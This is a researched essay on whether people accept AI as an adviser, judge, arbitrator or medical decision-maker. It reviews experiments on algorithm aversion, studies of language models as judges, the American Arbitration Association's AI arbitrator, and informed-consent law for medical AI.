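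Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. They found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, AI would score about 0.3 points lower than humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who rated a human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who rated an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

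Aversion was greater in transport and public safety than in business and management, and smaller in more realistic experiments. The two meta-analyses differ on robots, which drew the most negative responses in Zehnle and colleagues' data but stronger appreciation in Qin's. They used different sets of studies, and nobody randomly assigned robots or software to topics, so neither result shows how giving an AI a body would affect people's reactions.

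### From advice to authority

Someone who takes advice still makes the decision. Logg's participants could ignore the algorithm, and on average they moved less than halfway towards its estimate. They kept what Thibaut and Walker called decision control. A defendant facing an AI judge would lose that control, and would have to serve the sentence even if she found the reasoning unconvincing. People's willingness to take an algorithm's advice therefore shows that they think the advice has some value, but it is little evidence about whether they think the algorithm is entitled to decide.

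The studies of aversion have a similar limitation. Dietvorst's participants handed over a decision about their own bonus, and the students whose success they predicted had no say. Even this limited loss of control seems to matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

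*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) compared having a computer advise a doctor with having it make the decision itself. Participants considered the case of a child who had been hit by a car and would probably be paralysed. Surgery might cure him but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. When asked who should decide, 64 of 100 participants chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

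In most of their other studies, Bigman and Gray asked how permissible it was for a human or a machine to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| The child's surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The driving result corresponds to a d of about −1.6, more than seven times Zehnle's average. In the surgery case, participants who rated the machine had read that it chose to operate and that the child recovered, so their aversion was not simply an expectation that it would choose badly. Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. But when they gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions, people found its authority no more permissible.

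Better performance helped the computer only when participants compared it directly with a doctor. In that comparison, 7% of participants chose the computer when both had a 75% success rate, and 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. Other participants rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. For them, raising the computer's success rate from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference to how permissible they rated its role. Publishing accuracy figures may therefore do little to win acceptance for institutions, since a patient or defendant usually faces only one decision-maker. The two groups also answered different questions. Someone could want the computer to make the choice because the child is more likely to live, and still doubt that a hospital should give a computer that power.

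Impartiality might be a better argument for AI than accuracy, since freedom from bias is one of Leventhal's criteria of fair procedure. Marius Claudy, Karl Aquino and Maja Graso tested this for the allocation of scarce resources in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022). People valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it than humans, but still preferred a human to decide. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. People may therefore accept an AI because they distrust the officials it would replace, which is a weaker endorsement than thinking the AI has a right to decide.

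*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports one of the few experiments in which the decision affects the participants themselves. Participants earned money and were paired up, then chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's total earnings between them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), where Chugunova works. The researchers had given the human a possible reason to discriminate, but fear of bias did not explain the choice. After learning the result, participants rated human decisions more favourably than the algorithm's.

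This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring whether people accept an AI's authority, because the participants were subject to the decision and had money at stake. It also shows that people can choose an algorithm and still be dissatisfied with its decision, so an institution can't establish satisfaction just by citing how many people chose its AI. But the stakes were low, and many people might regard dividing a sum of money as impersonal, so the majority preference for the algorithm may not carry over to decisions about parole or surgery.

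In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* (2024), Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson tested how much performance matters. In a conjoint experiment, 9,000 respondents saw pairs of decision-makers and chose which should decide whether to release defendants before trial or approve bank loans. The decision-makers varied in whether they were human or algorithmic, how often their decisions led to crimes or unpaid loans, and their *false positive rates* (the share of people wrongly treated as risks), given separately for white and minority groups.

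With performance held equal, respondents tended to favour humans over algorithms. This tendency came from a subgroup who expected humans to do better in the real world, while another group expected algorithms to do better and favoured them. Respondents weighted the performance measures in much the same way for both kinds of decision-maker. These results support the instrumental account of procedural justice, on which people value a procedure for the results it produces. They also show how hard it is to hold beliefs about accuracy constant, because some respondents evidently did not treat the stated figures as conclusive. However, most respondents were judging as observers, and a defendant awaiting release might care about things the experiment did not vary, such as the chance to speak.

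### Is aversion a mistake?

Dietvorst and colleagues say in their subtitle that people "erroneously" avoid algorithms. That word is fair for their experiments, because participants earned money only for accuracy and the model was more accurate. Outside the laboratory, avoiding an algorithm is a mistake only if the algorithm is more accurate and accuracy is all that matters.

Whether an algorithm is better depends on what it predicts. The admissions model predicted a score that gave equal weight to grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of a graduate's employer, and later promotions and raises. An applicant who wants to run a small charity could believe the prediction and still object that the school has the wrong idea of success. An algorithm can also be more accurate on average while making more errors about one group, which is why Bansak and Paulson varied the false positive rates separately.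 A person whose only evidence of a system's accuracy is the vendor's claim has reason to be cautious, even if the system later proves accurate.

People may also want things that compete with accuracy, such as a hearing or someone who must answer for the decision. A job applicant can reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of wrongful rejection so that a person will read her application. It is harder to defend an observer who would keep a doctor who is less successful than an AI in charge of someone else's surgery, because the patient bears the added risk.

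Some aversion to algorithms seems mistaken by people's own standards. Dietvorst's participants gave up money they wanted. Many of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer once they could see how much better it did, which suggests that people who judge it without that comparison may overlook something they care about. A better test of whether an objection is reasonable is whether people still hold it when they are well informed about both options.

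Giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm can also be a mistake. Logg's participants did this when advice was labeled as algorithmic, and it helped them in the photograph task because the advice was almost perfect. In a later experiment, the algorithm gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. One did so on December 29, so anyone who had started with a higher estimate and deferred to the algorithm would have done worse.

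### Before and after capable language models

Most of these experiments predate capable language models, which can discuss a person's circumstances and explain a judgment in ordinary words. The algorithms in the studies by Dietvorst and by Logg were statistical models or simple averages, and Bigman and Gray's computers were fictional. Chugunova and Luhan first circulated their results in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, published in 2025, includes no article newer than 2022.

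Some of the old objections concerned what algorithms could do. Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and spotting overlooked candidates, which was reasonable when the model was a fixed formula. As AI improves, more decisions should move into the top row of Qin's table, where people see AI as more capable. Under Qin's framework, people will still resist AI wherever they want personal attention, unless they come to believe AI can provide that too.

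The trend in Zehnle's data fits the first part of this prediction. Aversion has declined over time and is close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgments of performance and competence. But later experiments may have asked about different products, so the decline does not prove that the same people changed their minds about the same decisions. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) likewise found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many people moved towards it, but many others did not.

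*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, in which people trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions. Participants especially distrusted advisers, human or AI, who favoured the greatest overall benefit even at some individuals' expense, and they expected AI to reason that way. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human one.

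## Would people accept an AI judge or arbitrator?

Judges and arbitrators make decisions that the losing side has to obey, and the people in a dispute may not have chosen to be there. Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied in 2022 that it was developing a robot judge for small claims, although some accounts of AI in law say that it is, including one by Chen and colleagues that cites a 2019 *Wired* article. Most of the evidence on whether people would accept an AI judge comes from experiments with imaginary ones. A US arbitration service in which AI drafts the award and a human signs it offers a partial test in real disputes.

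### The robot-court experiments

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 US adults, using quotas to match the population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the refund story, John wants his money back for a $2,500 camera, and an arbitrator must decide whether the lens has a smudge that discolours photographs. In the bail story, police have found four pounds of marijuana in John's car, and a court must judge whether he would flee or commit another offence before his trial. In the sentencing story, John waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery, and she died of a heart attack. He has pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and the court can give him five to fifteen years in prison.

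John is denied a refund based on a physical fact, denied bail based on a prediction, and given the maximum sentence based on a moral judgment.

The researchers also randomly varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was *interpretable*, meaning that someone could trace how the decision-maker had reached it. They used every combination of these features, a *factorial design* that let them estimate the effect of each feature separately. With three stories, this produced 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions.

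The text described the human and the algorithm as equally impressive. In the bail story, for example, both could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy". At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result. When the decision was not interpretable, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

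Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. On average they rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points lower than the human's. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and the difference was 0.578 points. They call this difference the *human-AI fairness gap*. The average ratings in the first study, calculated from its regression estimates, were:

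| Story | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The gap looks widest for sentencing, but the variation between stories is small enough that it could be due to chance. The story affected perceived fairness more than the decision-maker did. Participants thought an algorithm that sentenced John to fifteen years in prison was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have believed John about the smudge, whereas in the sentencing story he had admitted his crime.

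The gap is modest, between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. In the second study, the algorithm still scored about 4.1 when John had no hearing, just above the middle of the scale, which suggests that most people were not appalled.

Bigman and Gray's participants objected far more strongly to a machine deciding parole, a decision similar to bail. They rated the machine lower by 40% of the scale's length, compared with about 10% in the second robot-court study. The experiments differ in many ways, but the wording of the question may be an important difference. Bigman and Gray asked whether it was permissible for a machine to decide at all, while Chen and colleagues asked whether the procedure was fair. A person can think that an algorithm followed a fair procedure and still not think it should be allowed to send people to jail. The robot-court ratings are therefore evidence about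 procedural justice, and only indirectly about perceived legitimacy.

### Can a hearing and a clear decision close the gap?

In the second study, a hearing raised fairness ratings by an average of 0.287 points, and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295. Together the two additions almost exactly cancel the penalty for using an algorithm:

0.287 + 0.295 − 0.578 = +0.004

Chen and colleagues call this *algorithmic offsetting*. Their data support it, since participants rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision about the same as a human who offered neither. But a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain a decision. The algorithm with both features would trail a human who offers only a hearing by about 0.28 points, and would trail a human who offers both by the full original gap. An institution can therefore use offsetting to defend an AI judge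 only where the human alternative is poor, such as a hurried official who decides without a hearing and gives no usable reasons.

Such alternatives exist, and AI might make improving on them affordable. A court that cannot pay for a human hearing in every small claim might be able to provide an automated one. Chen and colleagues add that AI judges could let courts hear more cases in public, including disputes that now go to private arbitration.

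A hearing raised ratings even when an algorithm held it, which is surprising because people might see no point in pleading with a computer. Ratings rose by about 0.23 points when the algorithm held the hearing and by about 0.36 when a human did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first study found a larger difference in the same direction (0.13 for the algorithm and 0.47 for the human), also not statistically significant. A hearing before a machine may well help somewhat less than one before a person, but it still seems to help. About a fifth of participants later misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so the effect on people who noticed it was probably larger than these averages.

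The benefit of interpretability may be harder to get from current AI. The flowchart in the experiment let anyone reproduce the decision and see what would have changed it. A language model can write fluent reasons for a ruling, but they may not describe how it reached the ruling, and the experiment did not test such reasons. Full interpretability also has a drawback, which is that people can exploit rules they can see. If an AI judge gave owners of red cars higher fines because red cars tend to go faster, a reckless driver could lower her fines by repainting her car black, without slowing down.

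### Why do people rate AI judges lower?

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how often the decision-maker would be correct, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he'd had a good chance to make his arguments. They then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would also rate them equally fair.

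| Belief | Share of the fairness gap it explained |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Voice | 2.0% |

If these figures are right, the main obstacle to accepting an AI judge is that people doubt its competence, and a good record could remove much of that doubt. Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described it as accurate.

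The analysis cannot prove that these beliefs cause the gap. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human or an algorithm, but could not assign their beliefs about either. Someone who dislikes computers might call the algorithm both unfair and inaccurate, without either opinion causing the other. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but that would not account for a general dislike of technology. Participants also rated fairness before accuracy and thoroughness, so some may have decided that the procedure was unfair and then marked down its accuracy to match.

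The low figure for voice needs careful interpretation because the stories gave John the same opportunity to speak whether a human or an algorithm was deciding, so ratings of voice had little room to differ. Adding a hearing clearly raised fairness ratings, so the low figure does not mean that voice is unimportant.

Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could shrink or even reverse as algorithms are shown to work well. Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment casts doubt on this, because raising the computer's success rate did not make its role more acceptable to people who had no doctor to compare it with. Empathy may also matter. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review a study by Eiichiro Watamura and colleagues in which people who thought a judge was empathetic also trusted the judge more, whether it was human or AI. They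 saw the human judge as considerably more empathetic. Like Chen and colleagues' evidence, this is correlational, so neither study shows whether people mainly want a competent judge or an understanding one.

### Have attitudes changed since 2021?

Both robot-court studies predate ChatGPT, when few participants could have talked with a capable AI. People who now discuss legal problems with a chatbot may find a hearing before an AI less strange, or they may trust AI less because they have caught the chatbot making things up.

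The experiments have two further limits that better technology would not remove. First, John always lost, so the results cannot show whether people object to AI judges in general or only to those that rule against someone. Losers' reactions matter most for compliance, but a court also needs the winners and the public to respect its rulings. Second, every participant was an observer, and none faced months in jail as a defendant would.

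A more recent experiment suggests that the gap has not disappeared. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people online to rate the fairness of a legal decision described as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. People rated the AI's decision as less fair, both in its procedure and in how the decision-maker treated the people involved (*interactional* fairness). They rated the joint decision much like the human one.

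The joint result would be good news for courts that want to use AI under human supervision, but the sample is small. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each group had 88 people. Comparing two groups of that size would miss a gap as large as the one in the second robot-court study about 40% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people penalize a fully automated judge than that adding a human removes the penalty completely.

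Attitudes also depend on the task. Among the studies that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review, one by Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel found that people preferred AI in the early stages of a legal process and humans in the later ones. In another, by Benjamin Chen and Zhiyu Li, 87.7% of respondents thought that machine learning would make legal outcomes more determinate. Some of them still preferred a human judge, so people can evidently see predictability as an advantage of AI without wanting it to decide cases.

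Language models have since begun to do well at tasks that seemed to need a person, such as mediation. In one comparison with human mediators, evaluators rated the AI's choice of how to intervene as equal or better in 62% of cases, and its messages as equal or better in 84%. The evaluators were not expert mediators. Mediators also can't impose a result, so while these ratings are evidence that AI can communicate well in a dispute, they don't show that people would let it decide one.

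### Would an AI judge deserve acceptance?

People's acceptance of an AI judge may not match how well it decides. Three recent studies look at how language models behave when given a judge's work.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetically the text portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to behave more like the judges.

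They conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules regardless of how sympathetic the parties are. Whether this is a strength or a weakness is debatable. Judges are supposed to apply the law, and an unlikable defendant might well prefer one who does. But sympathy sometimes helps a judge notice something the rule-makers failed to anticipate. A court that adopted a formalist AI would be choosing a particular view of what judges are for, without giving the parties a say. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge differently.

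A model that is indifferent to sympathy can still be easy to sway. Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin had one AI argue for the prosecution and another for the defence before an AI judge, using evidence from real cases in England and Wales, Ireland and the United States. They tested 20 systems, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme contests. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

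A judge should be somewhat persuadable, or there would be no point in hearing arguments. But Suttle worries that a very persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocate. Human judges also respond to skilled lawyers, and only the same test on humans could show whether AI is worse. The finding still complicates the case for offsetting, because a hearing that makes an AI judge look fairer to the public also gives the better-represented side its best chance to persuade the AI.

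The third study favours AI more clearly. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who had sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Since nobody knows the correct sentence for a fictional crime, the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark for accuracy. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did.

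The result on consistency is important because a defendant's years in prison should not depend on which judge hears the case. The claim about accuracy is weaker because the study measured accuracy by closeness to the judges' average sentence. A model could score perfectly by matching that average, even if judges as a group punish the crime too harshly. The study also compared 123 individuals with three models, so the models may seem more consistent partly because there were so few of them. A justice system that relied on a single model would treat similar cases more consistently, but any flaw in the model would affect every defendant, and none could be assigned a more lenient judge.

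None of these studies shows that current models are ready to judge alone or that human judges set a high standard. Even models that only assist may influence the result. Legal Futures reports that the UK government has announced AI legal assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. Suttle points out that a model doing research and case analysis already shapes decisions, especially when the judge is short of time.

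### An AI arbitrator in practice

The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, opened their AI arbitrator to users on November 3, 2025. It first handled construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), and refined it with help from human experts. The American Arbitration Association describes a process that works as follows:

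1. Both parties agree to use the tool, either in advance or once a dispute has arisen.
2. The parties submit statements of their positions, with their evidence and legal authorities.
3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
4. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the key issues. The parties can comment on it for the arbitrator.
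5. The AI summarises and then analyses the key issues. The arbitrator can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analysis, which the parties never see.
6. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it, and the parties see only this final version.

The third and fourth steps give the parties a form of voice that courts seldom provide. A litigant before a human judge may not learn until the ruling whether the judge understood her argument, but here she can read the AI's account of it and correct any mistakes. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, argues in its *MAICON 2025 Highlights* that reflecting the parties' claims back to them can strengthen procedural fairness and make them readier to accept the outcome. This fits the research on voice, though confirming it would take a study of actual parties. The parties can check that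 the AI has recorded their arguments correctly, but they can't see how much weight it gave those arguments.

In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries about the last step, when the arbitrator reviews the AI's draft. People who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept them even when they contain errors, which is called *automation bias*. An arbitrator who starts with a finished draft could end up reviewing the AI's reasoning instead of reasoning independently. The American Arbitration Association answers that the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies, and that every award remains the arbitrator's own. This makes clear who is to blame for an error, but it does not show that arbitrators catch errors. The section on safeguards covers relevant experiments from 2026 on human judges who review algorithms' work.

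The tool has had little measurable use so far, and as of March 2026 it had not produced an award. For comparison, businesses brought almost 12,000 cases against one another in 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *2025 AAA Annual Report*, although many would not have qualified for the tool. The association has since opened the tool to two-party, documents-only commercial disputes. Its web page on the tool lists prizes from the technology and legal industries but doesn't say how many cases have been decided.

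The same page advertises savings of 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost, but these figures call for caution. The American Arbitration Association was already citing similar savings from "early testing" in 2025, before the tool had produced any award, so the original figures cannot have come from completed cases.

Requiring both sides to consent would keep use of the tool low even if many people liked the idea. If half of all parties were willing to use it, and the two sides in each dispute decided independently, both would agree in only a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). If one party in five were willing, both would agree in 4% of cases. People in a dispute also have reason to be wary when their opponent suggests the AI, since the opponent may expect to win that way. Agreement is easier to get in a contract, before anyone knows what the dispute will be about, but how much that agreement should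 count is open to question (see the section on valid consent).

The association has tried to overcome this reluctance with a *Resolution Simulator*, which takes one party's submission and produces a non-binding outcome using the same kind of AI reasoning. The law firm Dechert reported that the simulator would become available in June 2026. According to Quinn Emanuel, the association hopes that trying the AI with little at stake will make parties less sceptical. It may also make some more reluctant, because a party whose simulated case goes badly has a reason to withhold its agreement to using the AI in the real one.

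Gorer also fears a two-tier system, in which large disputes get a human's full attention and small ones get an AI's draft. But a subcontractor owed $8,000 may be choosing between an AI-assisted award and writing off the debt, because ordinary arbitration would cost too much. She could reasonably accept the AI and still think it unfair that a richer company never has to make that choice.

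## Will patients accept medical decisions made by AI, and must they be asked?

The losing party in a court case has to obey the judge, but a patient can normally refuse treatment, and a doctor who treats her without permission commits a legal wrong. Medical AI therefore raises two questions, whether patients will accept its decisions and whether a patient who was never told about the AI has really agreed to the treatment it recommended.

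### Uniqueness neglect

The best-known evidence that patients resist medical AI predates capable language models. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) compared people's reactions to human and automated providers of the same care. In the first experiment, business students could sign up for a free stress assessment. Some read that a doctor would carry it out and others that a computer would, and both providers had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. About 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor and about a quarter when it was a computer (Longoni and Morewedge, *Harvard Business Review*, 2019).

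The second experiment measured the preference in dollars, using a stress test that was 89% accurate whether a human or a computer performed it. Some of the 103 American participants read that the computer's test cost $50 and said how much they would pay to have a human perform it instead. Others started with the human's test and said how much they would pay for the computer's. People offered more to switch to the human than to switch to the computer.

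Longoni and colleagues explain this by *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that a machine will not account for what is particular about one's own case. A patient may accept that an algorithm works well for the average person but think she is not average. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human's decision, or when the patient was someone else. The last result suggests that observers in experiments may object less than patients would.

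The resistance also has limits, since participants clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record. Critics raised this point against Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had claimed a preference for humans only when all else is equal. A patient can dislike being treated by a machine and still choose it because it is more likely to get the right result.

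Later work supports the general finding better than it supports uniqueness neglect as the explanation. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Christopher Robertson and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 Americans to choose between an AI clinic and a human specialist. Weighted to match the US population, 52.9% chose the human, a much narrower lead than the stress assessment might suggest. More people chose the AI if their family doctor said it had proved more accurate, or if the clinic had counsellors trained to listen to patients. Saying that the AI tailored its work to the patient made no detectable difference, although uniqueness neglect predicts that it should. Perhaps patients want to be heard as well as accurately diagnosed, as the research on voice suggests.

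People may also resist medical AI because they find algorithms hard to understand. In experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that this contributes to resistance, but that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. Patients who reject AI as a "black box" may therefore be holding it to a standard that their doctors don't meet. A dermatologist, for example, can say why a mole worries her without being able to describe how she recognised it.

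### What patients say and what they do

Merely mentioning AI can make people think worse of medical advice. In two experiments with 2,280 participants, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* presented identical advice as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when AI was involved, and were less willing to follow it, even when a physician was involved too. The result for joint advice conflicts with Longoni's finding that people accept AI in a supporting role, and with the experiment in which people rated joint decisions by a judge and an AI much like a human judge's. Some participants may have pictured a doctor passing on a chatbot's answer, since the label "human + AI" doesn't specify who did the thinking.

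Patients in surveys broadly approve of AI as a tool but are much less willing to let it decide. The largest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered, 57.6% had a positive view of AI in health care, but 72.9% wanted physicians to lead decisions even at a slight cost in accuracy. Among patients in the poorest health, 29.2% held rather negative views, compared with 5.3% of those in very good health. The poorest-health group had only 199 people, but the difference is large, and medical decisions matter most to very sick patients.

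The survey in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026) shows a similar split:

| Statement | Favourable to AI | Unfavourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI would be useful in health care | 78% | 7% |
| AI would be safe in health care | 53% | 16% |
| AI would make fewer errors than doctors | 36% | 29% |
| A computer can be trusted to make medical decisions | 23% | 50% |

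Accuracy alone is unlikely to satisfy the respondents. They were more likely to expect fewer errors from AI than more errors, but half would not trust it to decide. 71% thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 93% said it was important to be treated as a person.

In practice, patients do sometimes accept diagnosis by AI. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial among people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, who need regular eye examinations to prevent loss of sight. One group was offered an examination at the diabetes clinic by an AI that gave a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. The other group was referred to an eye specialist and given some education. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the 83 in the other group. Of the 25 patients whose AI result was abnormal, 16 went on to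 see a specialist.

These families had agreed to join a trial of AI, and the AI examination spared them a second appointment. The trial therefore shows that they accepted the AI, but gives little evidence of whether they thought a machine was entitled to diagnose them. Still, convenience is part of most medical choices, and surveys about AI in the abstract leave it out.

### The doctrine of informed consent

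The law of informed consent began with rules about physical contact. A surgeon who operates without permission commits battery, even if the operation goes well. During the twentieth century, US courts added a duty to give patients the information they need to decide. A clinician must normally explain the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its main risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Exceptions include emergencies in which the patient is unconscious.

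No clinician can mention everything, so courts need a rule for what must be disclosed. US states are split roughly evenly between two rules. Under the *professional standard*, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same situation. Under the *reasonable-patient standard*, she must disclose whatever is *material*, meaning anything a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant to the decision.

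*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals case in Washington, DC, is the leading American authority for the reasonable-patient standard. A surgeon did not tell a young man that his back operation carried a 1% risk of paralysis, and the man became paralysed afterwards. The surgeon said that such warnings might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court rejected this reason for silence because the choice belonged to the patient. The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and added that doctors must disclose risks that they know, or should know, matter to the particular patient.

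In most US states, a patient who sues a doctor for not disclosing a risk must show that the risk came about and injured her, and that a reasonable person who had known of it would have refused the treatment. Many doctors could therefore use AI without telling their patients and not be liable, even if they had an ethical duty to tell them.

### Is the use of AI material?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen considers a man with prostate cancer. His doctor recommends surgery and explains its risks, but does not mention that an AI suggested surgery over monitoring the tumour. Cohen concludes that US law would generally not hold the doctor liable for leaving this out. The man knew what the operation involved and what the alternatives were. Doctors don't normally list the articles, colleagues and half-remembered lectures behind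 their advice, and the AI can be seen as one more source.

Cohen identifies several situations in which a court might decide otherwise: the patient asks about AI, the system is especially opaque, it plays an outsized part in the decision, or the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care. He thinks liability is uncertain even in these cases. Under the professional standard, the duty to disclose also depends on what doctors usually tell patients. If few doctors mention AI, a doctor who says nothing is following common practice, and the duty may never arise.

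Older cases about surgeons' experience raise a similar issue, because they concern who decides or operates rather than what the treatment is. Wisconsin's highest court held in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) that a jury could hear that a surgeon had not told his patient how little experience he had with a difficult brain operation. A Washington state appeals court ruled the next year, in *Whiteside v. Lukson*, that a surgeon had no duty to volunteer his inexperience. Under the Wisconsin approach, the use of AI is material to consent if it changes the patient's chances. A patient would have a stronger claim to know that a system had never been tested on people like her than to know that software had double-checked her scan.

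*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu (2025), cites surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use in their care. This suggests that the use of AI is material to many people. However, clinicians already use automatic electrocardiogram readers and risk calculators without discussing them with patients. Mello and colleagues would base what patients are told on how much harm a tool could do and whether patients could act on the information.

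### Whom should clinicians tell?

Some argue that clinicians should tell every patient when AI is used in their care. A patient who doesn't know about the AI cannot ask about it, refuse it or notice that it has made a mistake. Disclosure takes little effort, and patients who discover the AI later may feel deceived. Opponents reply that hospitals use so much software that patients would stop reading the notices. They can add that just labelling advice as coming from AI makes people less willing to follow it, even when it is good, so telling everyone could harm some patients' health.

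The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the surgeon in *Canterbury* made the same one. If a label changes patients' minds, that is evidence that they consider AI significant. A doctor who fears an irrational reaction can explain how well the system performs, and Robertson's experiment suggests that this works. The worry about too many notices is harder to answer, because a patient who receives twenty notices about scheduling software and spell-checkers may miss the one about the system that chose her dose.

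A second position is to tell patients only when AI replaces a clinician's judgment or adds a risk. Cohen suggests something close to this, as do Mello and colleagues. It focuses disclosure on cases where the information could change a decision, but it is hard to tell when AI has replaced judgment. A radiologist with thirty seconds to confirm each AI reading decides in name only, and a hospital that wants to avoid telling patients can call almost any system an adviser. It would help to apply the test suggested earlier for arbitrators, which is whether the human has a real chance to reach a different result and sometimes does.

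Others would let hospitals and regulators decide. Few patients can assess a model's error rates, just as few can assess a laboratory's blood analyser, and a committee that rejects a bad system protects all patients, including those who never read consent forms. But approval establishes only that a system is good enough to offer, and a particular patient may still prefer to wait for a doctor. An institution that saves money by using AI is also not a neutral judge of whether to use it.

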